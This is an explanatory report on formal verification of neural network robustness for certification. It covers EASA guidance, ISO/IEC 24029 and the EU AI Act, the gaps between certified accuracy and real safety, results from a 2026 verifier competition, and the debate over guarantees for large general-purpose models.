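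EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, now in Issue 02, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. ForMuLA addressed the paper's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. In slides on the project, Cofer (2023) called formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance", so a developer may offer a proof as evidence but doesn't have to. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, research still has to find practicable ways to comply with the concept papers in several areas.

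EASA has since moved from guidance towards rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In a paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA lists robustness testing as one of many items of evidence, alongside defined requirements, representative data, performance monitoring and a link to the aviation safety assessment. All of this evidence has to relate to the operating conditions that the developer declares for the system.

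ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and providers must, where appropriate, protect the system against inputs designed to make it fail. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).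 Article 15 applies to aircraft only indirectly, through aviation rules, which is why EASA presents its proposal as a response to that chapter of the Act.

None of ForMuLA, the concept paper, ISO/IEC 24029 and Article 15 sets a minimum certified accuracy. A universal minimum would make little sense, because the acceptable failure rate depends on what happens when the network is wrong and what else in the system would catch the error. Without a set minimum, the applicant has to argue that the network's certified accuracy supports the safety requirement.

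### From the score to safety

That argument can fail in several places. First, certified accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show which inputs failed certification. If 5% of a set of road-sign images show stop signs, a classifier can have 95% certified accuracy without a proof for any stop sign.

The verifier gives a verdict for each image, so the verdicts can be grouped by class, or by how much harm an error would do, without extra verification. Small groups have more sampling error, though. If the verifier proves all 50 stop signs in a test set robust, the true share of new stop signs it would prove robust could still be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, proofs for all of 10,000 random images would support a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. A claim of one in a million would take about three million images without a failure.

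The network may well classify an uncertified image correctly unless an attacker or very unlucky noise alters it in a way that causes an error.

Test images may also differ from what the system meets in operation. For the traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the developers trained a binarized network on German road signs, where it reached 96.45% clean accuracy. On classes that also exist in the German set, it correctly classified 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a certified accuracy of 96% on the German signs would have fallen by at least 14 points on the Chinese ones.

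One answer is to collect test data from the declared operating conditions, as EASA asks. Another is to compute certificates while the system runs. Suppose an attacker may have altered the true image x by up to ε, and the camera delivers x′. The true image then lies within the ball of radius ε around x′. If the system can prove that the network's prediction is the same throughout that ball, the network would have made the same prediction without the attack. This check needs no label and doesn't assume that the test set resembles conditions on the road. When the proof fails, the system can slow down, ask a person or use another sensor.

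Runtime certificates are the best reply to the objection about test data, but they have limits. A network can misclassify an unaltered image and still get a certificate for its answer. An attacker may not be able to change a certified answer but can push many images into the fallback, so the fallback must itself be safe. It may also be used often, since up to 34% of the CIFAR-10 test images would go there for the CNN-7 network, which has 66% certified accuracy. A verifier that needs minutes per image would be too slow for a moving car. Lipschitz networks are better suited because their certificate takes a single forward pass.

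A third gap is that the proofs cover only the balls around the test images. Even 10,000 balls fill a vanishingly small part of the space of possible images, and a proof for one ball doesn't extend to the others. This matters less for a claim about averages. If the test images are a random sample of those the system will see in operation, the certified share estimates the proportion of new images that would get a proof. A claim about every input requires properties proved over whole regions of the input space, like those of ACAS Xu.

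Some benchmarks cover the entire state space. Cersyve, for example, tests whether a controller's safety certificate holds in every state, using nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. Three tools solved all twelve instances in 2026, with six proofs and six counterexamples. This approach doesn't suit image classifiers, because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show a stop sign.

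An image generator can partly extend verification beyond recorded images. A benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway connects such a generator to the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. For 59 of them, they proved that the steering output stays close to that of a simple linear model over a range of positions. The proofs cover positions that no camera recorded, but only with scenery that the generator can produce.

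Finally, a norm ball may not match a real hazard. It can be too strict, because if the budget is large enough to turn a badly written 1 into a 7, the network may be right to change its answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often this happens. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 695 images. They checked these counterexamples by hand and judged that 79 showed a digit that could reasonably pass for the network's answer, which is 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. For one CIFAR-10 network, the count was 35 out of 615, or 5.7%.

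These false alarms had little effect on the share of images proved robust. Afzal and colleagues used a group of other classifiers to determine every acceptable label for each original image, then searched again for a counterexample with a label outside that set. The number of MNIST images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. For nearly all the rest, the verifier still found such a counterexample.

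Certified accuracy at 8/255 doesn't cover rain, glare or a tilted camera, which change an image by far more than that. The natural answer is a threat model built for the application. For sensor errors with a known limit, a box around the measurement is already the right model. For camera movement, the provable range is still tiny. On the MetaRoom benchmark, which uses indoor scenes, the best tools proved 93 of 100 instances and refuted 6, but each instance covers only about a hundredth of a millimetre of movement, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, in either direction. Covering one centimetre of movement would take 500 such intervals, covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000, and covering every combination of the two would take a million proofs per image.

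### How far verification has scaled

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the larger image networks in the 2026 competition.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Three binarized networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
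| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 and 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 instance. Some VGG16 instances change only one pixel, so most of the network's units stay stable. In the transformer instances, every pixel can change by up to 1/255. The transformers' attention layers also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the image, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU.

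None of these shares is a certified accuracy, because the people who built the benchmarks selected the instances. For the transformers, they removed images for which a PGD attack succeeded or a simple bound was enough to prove robustness. This left the hard cases, on networks with two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%.

The selection also makes false proofs hard to detect, because if a thorough attack on an image failed during selection, a later search is unlikely to find a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. If the proofs are valid, this is the most impressive result of the competition, but ACT received penalties on two other benchmarks. An assessor should treat the 77 extra proofs as unconfirmed.

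Correct behavior is harder to specify for object detectors than for classifiers, because detectors report several objects and their positions. The YOLO benchmark uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2 on images of 52 × 52 pixels. Its property requires at least one predicted box to keep the correct label with enough confidence, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances. A detector could satisfy the property and still report a pedestrian who isn't there.

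### The dispute over large general-purpose models

People disagree about whether such guarantees can ever extend to large language models and other general-purpose systems. Optimists can point to the pace of progress, since ACAS Xu instances that once took days now take seconds, and to AI's help in building verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties.

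The more ambitious proposals would prove properties of a system's behaviour without bounding every unit of a large model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues suggest combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. A large AI system could then propose a plan or a controller, and the proof would concern only the proposal, not how the system arrived at it.

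Sceptics doubt that anyone can supply the other two parts. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that nobody can model things like human biology precisely enough for a proof about the model to settle what happens in reality. The specification is no easier to supply, because "the answer doesn't help anyone do harm" isn't a formula in the way that "the margin stays positive" is. Size is a further obstacle to verifying the network itself. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than the transformers in the competition, on which the best tool that incurred no penalties left over a third of the instances undecided.

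A possible compromise is to verify only a small network that screens inputs before they reach a larger system. The developers of the safeNLP benchmark suggest that networks like theirs could do this. In the benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units uses them to put the sentence in one of two classes, for example whether or not a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. Two tools settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

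Such a proof covers the small network but not the language model that precedes it, and some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Sceptics are right that no existing result comes close to a safety guarantee for a whole general-purpose model. Their case is weaker against guarantees for components that have few inputs and a rule people can write down, because verifiers already settle many such questions in under two minutes.
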